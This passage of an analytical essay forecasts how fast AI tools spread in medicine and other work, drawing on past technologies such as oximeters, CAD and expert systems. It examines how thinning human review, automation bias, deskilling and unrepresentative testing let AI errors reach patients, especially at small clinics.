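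Large firms are more likely to adopt AI. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, compared with 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Most adopters used it in three functions or fewer. Some workers used AI at firms that had not adopted it, much as some doctors consult chatbots without telling their hospital.

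### Tools that faded

All four medical histories cover tools that reached wide use, so a forecaster who compares AI only with them will expect every tool to spread widely. Russell's sample of five hospital technologies has the same bias. Early diagnostic programs did not reach wide use.

In the 1970s researchers began to build *expert systems*, programs that reasoned from rules or facts supplied by specialists. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues wrote at Stanford, asked a doctor a long series of questions about a patient with a serious infection and then recommended antibiotics. In a blind comparison, outside specialists rated its advice at least as highly as that of Stanford's own infectious-disease doctors, but hospitals never used it in routine care. INTERNIST-1, a program from the University of Pittsburgh, covered much of internal medicine and did about as well as hospital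 doctors on difficult published cases. It and its successor for personal computers faded from practice.

Expert systems lacked nearly all the conditions that favoured the oximeter. Accuracy was not the main obstacle, at least for MYCIN. Hospitals kept their notes on paper, so a doctor had to type in everything the program needed to know, which could take longer than deciding unaided. Most doctors did not feel they needed help with diagnosis. No insurer paid for a consultation with a computer, and it was unclear who would be responsible for bad advice.

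Doctors have now taken up tools for a similar job, mostly to look up research and sometimes to help with diagnosis. A doctor can ask a chatbot a one-sentence question on a phone between patients. Chatbots also draw on far more knowledge than MYCIN did, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference in uptake comes from convenience. But it suggests that a stalled tool can succeed later in another form, and that forecasters should ask why the earlier one stalled.

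Doctors can also take up a tool and then abandon it, as they did with gastric freezing and high-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer. To find out how common failure is, researchers could start with a list made before anyone knew which tools would succeed, such as the AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2018, and count how many hospitals still use each one.

### A procedure for forecasting one niche

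The histories support a simple procedure.

1. Define the niche by task, setting, payer and decision-maker, and choose a date and a measure. Adoption and depth of use need separate forecasts.
2. Score the niche from 0 (no) to 2 (yes) on the five conditions, with 1 for "partly" or "unclear".
3. Pick the closest past case by who pays and who decides. A similar machine is a weaker match.
4. Calculate a range from a slow and a fast past growth rate, and allow for a stall or an outright failure.
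5. Name an observation that would change the forecast.

The table scores two old tools and two current niches.

| Condition | Oximeters in operating rooms, 1983 | Expert systems, about 1980 | AI second readers in US mammography | Scribes in small rural practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The decider feels the benefit | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The tool pays for itself | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The work changes little | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
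| The group can afford and run it | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| The law favours its use | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

The totals are only a rough guide, because anyone who scores the two old tools today already knows what happened to them, and nobody has tested whether the five conditions deserve equal weight. If Ali and colleagues are right that the conditions act together, a zero on one condition may matter more than the total. A zero also suggests which condition would cause a stall.

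### AI second readers in American mammography

This niche consists of American clinics where one radiologist reads each screening mammogram. The AI acts as a second reader and alerts the radiologist to anything suspicious. The clinic's owner decides whether to buy it, and insurers mostly pay nothing extra for it.

The closest past case is CAD, which did the same task in the same clinics, under the same kind of owner. Newer AI has helped radiologists find more cancers in large European studies, whereas CAD did not help in American clinics. But CAD earned a fee, unlike newer AI.

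Among surveyed members of the Society of Breast Imaging, 47 percent had installed AI that detects breast cancer. Members of a specialist society are probably ahead of other clinics, so the table uses an assumed national share of 35 percent at the start of 2026 and projects it to the end of 2030. The two growth curves have a ceiling of 100 percent.

| Assumption | Past case | Share of clinics, end of 2030 |
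|---|---|---|
| Stall soon after 2026 | None needed | about 40% |
| Growth rate of 0.33 a year | Hospital records before the subsidy | about 74% |
| Growth rate of 0.6 a year | CAD with its fee | about 90% |

A reasonable forecast is 40 to 75 percent if insurers pay no separate fee for AI readings, and 75 to 90 percent if Medicare introduces one soon. Some clinics already ask women to pay for an AI reading themselves. These payments could partly replace an insurer's fee, but women who can't afford them would go without.

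The forecast should also change if a randomised trial in clinics with a single reader reports its results. A clear gain in dangerous cancers found early would strengthen the case for a fee. A rise in recalls without such a gain would resemble CAD's results and give insurers a good reason not to pay.

### Scribes in small rural practices

This niche consists of doctors outside metropolitan areas who own their practice or share it with a few partners. They write the notes, choose the software and pay for it themselves.

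England's family doctors are a closer precedent for the adoption of AI scribes than the small practices that were slow to adopt electronic records even with a subsidy. Those records added to doctors' typing, while scribes reduce it. The English doctors chose their own systems and saved work from the start. There is no yearly count of their adoption from which to calculate a growth rate, so the forecast range has to come from other data.

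In the AMA's 2026 survey, 28 percent of doctors used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes. Hospitals outside metropolitan areas trail others by about 10 percentage points in having a scribe, so suppose that 20 percent of doctors there used one at the start of 2026. Suppose also that the share can't exceed 90 percent, because some doctors and patients will refuse to have visits recorded. At a growth rate of 0.25 a year, the rate for electronic records among office doctors after 2010, the share reaches 45 percent by the end of 2030. At the oximeter's rate of 0.9, it reaches 87 percent.

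The score of 7 supports a forecast in the upper half of that range. The main threat is cost, because the extra patients that scribe users see bring in little money and a small practice has no IT department to connect the scribe to its records. If the companies that sell record systems to small practices start to include a scribe in the standard price, the forecast should move towards 87 percent.

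Fewer doctors will use a scribe for most visits than will adopt one. At the five academic centres, 32 percent of adopters used their scribe in more than half of their visits. If rural doctors do the same, 14 to 28 percent of doctors in this niche would use one for most visits by the end of 2030. Practice owners who pay for a scribe themselves may use it more, or drop it.

### Decades or years

Both forecasts assume that AI will spread at speeds seen before. Researchers and writers disagree about that.

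In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI will bring change slowly. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so the term includes technologies with large effects. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, deciding to adopt them, and reorganising work around them. Each step takes time, so they expect large economic effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly.

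Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. Productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect safety to slow uptake wherever errors can do serious harm. They cite Epic's sepsis prediction tool, which did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. But hospitals had adopted the tool before anyone found the flaw, which suggests that danger does not always slow adoption.

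The other side makes three main arguments.

AI needs no installation, so people can use a new model on the day of its release, on devices they already own. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history, noting that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that access is only one step in adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access probably made the spread slightly faster.

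**AI improves while it spreads.** Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an outside review of the essay, suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas factories had to adapt to the electric motor. Firms that use AI boldly might also take business from cautious ones, as Uber did by ignoring taxi laws. oliviahelens' *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that gradual early effects would not show that past technologies are the right comparison. Improvement also makes it harder to forecast adoption by fitting curves, because it can raise the ceiling on adoption, as it did for CT scanners.

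**Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress.** Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. An earlier check, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, found forecasts closer to the results. The median forecast for an extremely hard mathematics test was 40 percent, and the best result was 40.7 percent. A cybersecurity test was the only one where the result beat the median forecast by as much as 20 points.

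Most of these forecasts concern what AI can do, not what professionals do with it. Models beat radiologists on benchmark tests long before half of radiologists used any. Todd also checked revenue, which is closer to a measure of actual use. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. Customers were spending much more on AI than expected, though revenue doesn't show which professions the money came from.

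### AI, the internet and the personal computer

How fast AI seems to be spreading depends on the starting date. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, count from the first usable product, which they take to be GPT-2 in 2019 for generative AI. Others count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The table uses Esposito and Zhang's figures for American workers, with the IBM PC of 1981 as the later starting point for the personal computer.

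| Technology | Share of workers using it on the job | Years since first usable product | Years since mass-market product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 46% in 1993 | 16 | 12 |
| Internet | 42% in 2001 | 6 | 6 |
| Generative AI | 45% in spring 2026 | 7 | 3.5 |

Measured from the earlier start date, AI is spreading about as fast as the internet did. Measured from the later one, it is spreading nearly twice as fast as the internet did and more than three times as fast as the personal computer did. The later date seems fairer to me, since hardly any professional could have done useful work with GPT-2.

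The pattern is similar at home. Esposito and Zhang report that 39 to 45 percent of adults used generative AI five to six years after GPT-2. Household internet access reached that level after five years, and household computer ownership after 22. But a household had to buy a computer, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free, so we can infer less from quick uptake of AI than from quick uptake of computers.

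Most people who use generative AI don't use it heavily. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62 percent of people surveyed used generative AI in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users, about 15 percent of everyone surveyed, used it every day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 but spent only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours on it.

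In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, which presents a University of Pennsylvania model, Arnon found that 40 to 50 percent of workers use a major new technology by the end of its first decade, after which adoption slows sharply. Assuming AI would follow a similar path, he estimated it would raise productivity by 1.5 percent by 2035.

In less than four years, workers' use of AI has already reached the range Arnon gives for ten years after ChatGPT's release. Either AI will spread further than earlier technologies did, or it reached the usual slowdown early. The surveys do not settle which, since Stanford's lab reports that two of them show use at work still rising towards 50 percent, while a third shows a fall.

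Arnon's result also assumes that AI will affect just under 10 percent of the economy. He estimated that it could affect 40 percent but assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to automate only 23 percent of that work. The 23 percent comes from a 2024 study of computer vision, a different kind of AI from the language models that now write code and notes. Arnon warns that his model leaves out new products and any effect of AI on innovation.

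Firms are adopting AI more slowly than workers. According to Esposito and Zhang, 17 percent of American employers used AI in at least one business function in November 2025 and 24 percent in October 2026. That growth rate, about 0.47 a year, is slower than CAD's. If it continued toward a ceiling of 100 percent, half of firms would use AI by 2029 and nine in ten by about the end of 2033. Those dates are much sooner than "decades", but they are only for first use, and fuller use can take longer. Many rural hospitals still lacked the advanced functions of electronic records after nearly every hospital had one.

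Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for medicine than for software. Their essay described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, but developers at AI companies have since handed most of their coding to AI. In at least one niche, then, the reorganisation of work took years instead of decades. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself, and Google DeepMind's chief already credits AI self-improvement for some of the lab's gains.

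In medicine, a person still signs nearly every scan report and note, and better models alone will not change the payment rules and insurance contracts that require it. The best evidence on how fast AI will spread would be a regular count of work hours by profession, including the hours people spend checking AI's work. If the share of medical or legal work done with AI began to rise as steeply as it has in software, the claim that adoption will take decades would be hard to defend.

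## When human review thins, and where AI errors collect

The forecasts for mammography clinics and rural practices count how many will use AI. Patients are also affected by the AI mistakes that get past whoever checks the output, and wider use brings more of these unless the AI or the checking improves. A simple formula shows what their number depends on:

uncaught errors = cases × share handled with AI × AI error rate × (1 − catch rate)

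The figures in this example are invented.

| | Large centre | Small clinics together |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Share handled with AI | 80% | 40% |
| Cases handled with AI | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| AI error rate | 2% | 5% |
| AI errors | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 50% |
| Uncaught errors | 160 | 500 |

The small clinics handle a fifth of the AI cases but account for three-quarters of the errors that reviewers miss. The same software could plausibly do worse there because the clinics' patients and scanners differ from those in the maker's tests, and their reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors because the clinics have no specialist. Reviewers as good as the centre's would cut the clinics' uncaught errors from 500 to 100, while an AI error rate as low as the centre's would cut them only to 200. A national survey would find that reviewers catch 75 percent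 of AI errors, which is too high for the clinics and too low for the centre.

The formula gives a misspelt name and a missed cancer the same weight. It also leaves out correct outputs that reviewers change for the worse, and mistakes people would make without AI. Leaving out those human mistakes matters most where the alternative to AI is no test at all.

### More images for each reader

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors because cases multiply faster than the people who check them. Radiology has long faced this pressure. McDonald, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Changes in Utilization and Technological Advancements of Cross-Sectional Imaging*, counted every CT and MRI scan at the Mayo Clinic from 1999 to 2010. Scans rose from 84,409 to 147,336 a year, and the images in them from 9.3 million to 94.3 million. To keep up over an eight-hour day, a radiologist had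 to interpret 2.9 images a minute in 1999 and 16.1 in 2010, or one every three to four seconds.

These figures also imply that the clinic added reading shifts about as fast as it added scans, so a radiologist read about 12 scans a day in both years. The average scan grew from about 110 images to about 640. Radiologists scroll quickly through thin slices, so their work grew more slowly than the number of images, but each scan had many more places where something could go unnoticed.

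More recent American figures come from 46 million examinations at about 170 sites. According to Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden*, the number of examinations rose by about 31 percent between 2018 and early 2024, but the average radiologist's daily load barely changed, from 49.1 to 49.4, mainly because there were more radiologists. The busiest quarter went from 56.6 examinations a day to 73.9 and also worked more days, while the least busy quarter fell from nearly 79 a day to 54. Because the two groups changed places, the researchers seem to have grouped radiologists by their workload at the end of the period, which exaggerates how concentrated the work has become.

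A shortage of readers can also cause delays, though a patient who waits longer may still get a careful reading. A study of 2.9 million Medicare examinations, reported by Imaging Technology News (2026), found that the time between an outpatient scan and its reading rose by 27 percent in 2024 and by 177 percent over the decade. The number of American radiologists per 100,000 people was almost the same in 2025 (11.5) as in 2010 (11.1), according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*.

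Britain has fewer radiologists per person, and the number of scans is growing faster than the number of radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which every radiology department in the country answered, reports that complex scans such as CT and MRI grew by 5.9 percent a year over five years, while the number of consultant radiologists grew by 3.9 percent a year. At those rates, complex scans per consultant would rise by about 10 percent in five years. At the latest year's rates of 9 percent for scans and 4.3 percent for consultants, they would rise by about 25 percent.

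The load has grown even faster at night and at weekends, when fewer staff are on duty. Bruls and Kwee (2020), in *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours*, found that on-call work at a large Dutch hospital had quadrupled since 2006. *Workload and diagnostic yield of acute neuroradiology scans during on-call hours* reports that urgent brain, head and neck imaging outside office hours rose by 130 percent at another European hospital between 2009 and 2023.

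AI has not yet relieved the pressure on radiologists. Three-quarters of British radiology departments use it, but nearly three-quarters of those using it to help interpret images told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had no effect on their workload. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, which models how many hours AI could save, predicts that growth in scanning will more than cancel the saving, although many of its inputs are the author's own estimates.

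All of these studies measured work, not missed findings. They make a falling catch rate plausible but do not show that one has happened.

### One reader instead of two

A screening programme can also remove a reviewer on purpose. In Sweden's MASAI trial, about nine in ten mammograms in the AI group were read by one radiologist instead of two, and cancers diagnosed between screenings did not become more common.

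When a programme drops one of its two readers, the protection it loses depends on how often both readers miss the same errors. If each catches 80 percent of the AI's errors and their misses are unrelated, the pair catches 96 percent, and dropping one reader raises the uncaught share from 4 to 20 percent. If the second reader catches only 30 percent of what the first misses, the pair catches 86 percent, and the uncaught share rises from 14 to 20 percent. The second case is more realistic, because readers tend to find the same cancers difficult. Most of the radiologists in the Swedish trial were experienced, so a programme that copied the procedure with less experienced readers could get a worse result.

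Software companies can reduce human involvement in code changes without anyone's permission. About 12 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind go through without a human steering or contributing to them.

### Reliance and lost skill

Even reviewers with plenty of time may trust the software too readily (automation bias) or lose the skill to disagree with it (deskilling).

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for deskilling at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the software switched on automatically for some days and off for others, so the same doctors still did some examinations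 without it. The researchers compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 examinations with it.

| | Before the software arrived | Afterwards, software off | Afterwards, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. On days without the software, they found adenomas in a fifth fewer patients than before it was introduced. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and appeared at all four clinics.

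Other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggested that doctors may have been rushed or tired. He doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Allan Tucker of Brunel University thought the study was solid and saw automation bias in its results.

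The last column of the table partly supports the sceptics. In pooled trials, such software raised detection by about 8 percentage points, yet the Polish doctors found slightly fewer adenomas with it than they had found unaided before. That difference could be chance, but something else, such as a change in the patients, may have lowered detection both with and without the software. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, although there were too few for a reliable comparison.

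A Norwegian study published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no lasting loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

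| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped only the less experienced doctors, and neither group did significantly worse once it was gone. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.69, so a lasting loss of that size is unlikely among the Norwegian doctors. The result for the less experienced group is harder to interpret because they had well over a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss, and some did only a few examinations in that phase.

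The Norwegian paper, which shares an author, Yuichi Mori, with the Polish one, offers an explanation that fits both results. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors could start looking less hard within weeks of using the software and recover once it is gone. A three-year Japanese study also found that doctors' unaided detection held up, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

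So far, there is better evidence that doctors come to rely on software than that they lose skill. Reliance alone can cause harm when the software fails for a day, or when it is running but wrong. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers of mammograms detected significantly less when they expected AI support, and another in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less during a colonoscopy with AI. The readers who missed unmarked cancers with CAD behaved similarly. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy at every level of experience, and most among the least experienced. If that holds in practice, the Norwegian trainees who gained most from the software may also be the least able to notice its mistakes.

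### Places without a specialist

AI is most useful where specialists are scarce, and those places also have the fewest people who can judge its output. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that Britain's small acute hospitals have 43 percent fewer radiologists than they need, compared with 30 percent for teaching hospitals and 19 percent for specialist ones. Over the past five years, the number of consultant radiologists grew by 4.1 percent a year in larger hospitals and shrank by 1.4 percent a year in small and medium ones. Temporary doctors, who fill 19 percent of consultant posts in small acute hospitals, mostly report scans and do less of the auditing that would show how well a department or its software performs.

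AI can reduce errors even where specialists are scarce. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) describes a randomised trial covering nearly 40,000 visits at 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi, in which clinicians with an AI consultation tool made fewer errors of diagnosis and treatment. The clinicians and the tool checked each other's work. Topol is more worried about chatbots that advise patients directly with too little oversight by a clinician, and notes that nobody yet has objective data on whether they do more good than harm.

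### Results that no clinician checks

A regulator can reduce the share of AI errors that human reviewers catch to nearly zero by allowing software to give a result by itself. The FDA first did this in April 2018 for IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the device correctly identified 87.2 percent of patients with the disease and 90.7 percent of those without it in a trial of 900 people. Its maker accepts liability for the results, which is unusual.

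An eye specialist examines the patients the device wrongly refers and finds nothing, but nobody rechecks the patients it wrongly clears until their next test.

An AI test that no doctor reviews can still be better than the usual practice of telling patients to book an eye examination, which many never do. According to *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop*, AI testing in children's diabetes care raised the share of young patients screened from 49 to 95 percent. Suppose 100 young patients have retinopathy. If 49 percent are screened, 51 cases go undetected even if the eye doctors miss nothing. If AI tests 95 percent, about 17 go undetected, because 5 patients are never tested and the software misses about 12 of the rest, assuming it works as well in young people as it did in its trial.

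In England, by contrast, the national programme already screens over 80 percent of people with diabetes, and trained people grade the photographs, as Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes. There the same software would replace a human grader rather than screen people who would otherwise go unscreened, so its misses would be a net loss unless it missed fewer cases than the graders do.

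American clinics have hardly used these devices. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) reports that, in the records of nearly 5 million patients with diabetes at 62 health-care organisations, only 0.09 percent had received an AI eye test by the end of 2023. The rate of AI testing was 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023, while remote imaging read by people grew by 185 percent. The maker of IDx-DR says more than 1,000 clinics have its device, so it may get very little use in many of them. The study does not cover the whole country and counts only tests that clinics billed for.

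Autonomous eye testing has had its own billing code since 2021, and its maker carries the liability, two advantages most medical AI lacks. Adoption still stalled, so a regulator's permission to skip human review did not by itself lead to much unreviewed medicine. Hutton lists the remaining obstacles as cost, low awareness and the difficulty of fitting the test into a clinic's routine.

More than 80 percent of the patients who got an AI test were in the South, and almost half were Black, about twice the share among patients who had other kinds of eye imaging. This may be good, since people who rarely see an eye doctor gain most from a test in the family clinic. But if the software works worse for some groups, these patients will bear the errors.

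Prescribing may be the next area where human review thins. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system renew some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

### Why rare errors slip through

A better AI can make its reviewers worse. Suppose a reviewer spends two minutes on each output and doubts 90 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones. The table shows what 1,000 outputs look like to this reviewer at three AI error rates.

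| AI error rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of doubts that prove right | Review time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% | 22 minutes |
| 1% | 9 | about 50 | 15% | 3.7 hours |
| 0.1% | about 1 | about 50 | 2% | 37 hours |

At the highest error rate, most of the reviewer's doubts are justified, and the reviewer catches nearly three errors an hour. At the lowest, about 98 percent of the doubts are unfounded, and the reviewer works for nearly a week between catches. Most people would start to doubt less. For the same reason, doctors learned to click past drug alerts and radiologists learned to dismiss CAD's marks.

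Psychologists find the same thing in laboratory searches, where people miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, which they call the prevalence effect. The catch rate in the formula therefore depends on the error rate. If an AI's error rate halves from 2 to 1 percent while the catch rate falls from 90 to 80 percent, the number of errors that get through stays at 2 per 1,000 cases.

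Reviewers also can't easily tell when they have started missing errors. A radiologist who finds none all week may be working with excellent software or may have stopped noticing its faults. The exception is work where errors soon become obvious, as when faulty code crashes.

### Patients missing from the tests

A device's error rate is an average over the people in its tests. Suppose a maker tests software on a sample in which 90 percent of patients belong to a group with an error rate of 2 percent and 10 percent belong to a group with an error rate of 8 percent. The average is 2.6 percent, which looks acceptable. At a clinic where 60 percent of patients belong to the second group, the same software has an error rate of 5.6 percent, and the staff see equally confident output for both groups.

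Unrepresentative testing was a problem in medicine before AI. Manufacturers tested pulse oximeters mostly on people with light skin, for example. The National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment* warns that software developed on unrepresentative data may do worse for patients in other regions, poorer patients, older and disabled people, and groups that medicine has long served badly. It calls for insurers to include local testing and continued monitoring among their conditions for paying for AI.

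This matters more than the size of these groups suggests, because the formula multiplies the AI's error rate by the share of errors that reviewers miss. Patients missing from test data often use clinics with few specialists, so both rates can be high for the same people. In the invented example, the AI's error rate at the clinics is 2.5 times the centre's, and the clinics' reviewers miss five times as large a share of the errors, so a case handled with AI there is 12.5 times as likely to end in an uncaught error.

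### The sepsis model and local checks

Epic's sepsis model is the best-known example of a tool that spread before hospitals had checked it on their own patients. Hospitals could switch it on inside the record system they already had. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the model's warnings with what had happened to their hospital's patients and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

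Epic released a revised version in 2022 that relied less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, and it advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 result is therefore a poor guide to how well the current model works. It is still good evidence that a developer's accuracy figure may not hold at another hospital, and that hundreds of hospitals can use a tool for years before one of them discovers the problem.

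Paige Nong and colleagues surveyed American hospitals about their predictive models and reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that many had not tested the models' accuracy on their own patients, and even more had not tested them for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to have run these tests.

Small hospitals have a statistical problem as well as a financial one, because they have few sepsis patients on whom to measure what share of cases a model catches. If the true share is 80 percent, a large hospital with 1,000 past cases would get an estimate accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. A small one with 30 cases could get anything from about 66 to 94 percent, and could not tell a good model from a mediocre one. The advice that every hospital should test its own software is sound for large hospitals, but small ones would have to pool their records or rely on a test at a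 hospital with similar patients.

### Does slow uptake protect review?

Uneven adoption of AI can look like a safeguard. While some hospitals work without AI, their doctors keep practising unaided, and researchers can compare them with doctors who use it. If large hospitals adopt AI first, as they did with CT, the people best able to spot faults will encounter them first, and smaller hospitals can wait for a corrected version. The Norwegian colonoscopy results favour this view, because experienced doctors kept their skills. The tiny number of autonomous eye tests also favours it, because regulators have time to study the tests before they become common.

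Evidence from the cheaper tools supports the other reading, that AI reaches the weakest sites with the least review. Among hospitals that use Epic's records, large ones were only modestly ahead in adopting AI scribes, and a doctor or lawyer who works alone can use a chatbot on the same day as anyone else. A lawyer without colleagues has nobody to catch an invented citation before it reaches the judge. Britain's small hospitals are losing radiologists while the large ones gain them. The sepsis model shows that early adoption by strong hospitals doesn't protect anyone unless one of them tests the tool and publishes the result.

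Which reading is right probably depends on how a tool arrives. If it needs a machine, a budget and a committee, strong sites adopt it first, and slow uptake does give the others more time. If it comes in a software update or on a phone, weak sites get it almost at once, and their lack of reviewers matters from the first day. Most of the AI now spreading among doctors and lawyers comes through software updates or phones.

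The second reading would be much weaker if small hospitals caught as large a share of AI errors as big ones using the same tool. It would be stronger if uncaught errors per 1,000 cases rose as a tool moved from teaching hospitals to small ones, or if doctors at sites without AI began to outperform AI users on days when the software was down.

### What hospitals and regulators could count

Hospitals could measure the catch rate by planting errors. Airport security managers already do this by projecting images of weapons onto the X-rays of harmless bags. A hospital could slip 200 known mistakes into its reviewers' queue over a few months, with a safeguard that removes any they miss before it reaches a patient's record. If reviewers caught 150, the catch rate would be 75 percent, give or take 6 points. This estimate would be somewhat too high, because planting errors makes them more common,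 which keeps reviewers more alert.

Rereading a random sample of finished cases avoids that problem. At a good site, a specialist might reread 1,000 cases to find two uncaught errors. At the small clinics in the invented example, rereading 400 cases would turn up about ten. Rereading therefore takes the least work per error found where errors are most common, and a regional hospital could do it for nearby clinics.

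The Polish clinics offer a way to monitor doctors' reliance on AI. A department could switch its software off on randomly chosen days and track what its doctors find, using the same measure each year. Patients would lose any benefit from the software on those days, so this method suits tools whose benefit is small or uncertain.

Regulators could ask the makers of autonomous devices for something similar. Each year, human graders could check a random sample of the photographs the software cleared, since nobody else looks at those patients. England's graders could do this as part of their normal work if the programme ever adopted such software.

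A simpler tool for insurers is a billing code for every use of AI in a reading or a note, even if the code pays nothing. Researchers could track AI eye tests only because those tests had their own code. Insurers could use the new codes to see which clinics use AI and how heavily, and so decide where to send reviewers to reread samples.
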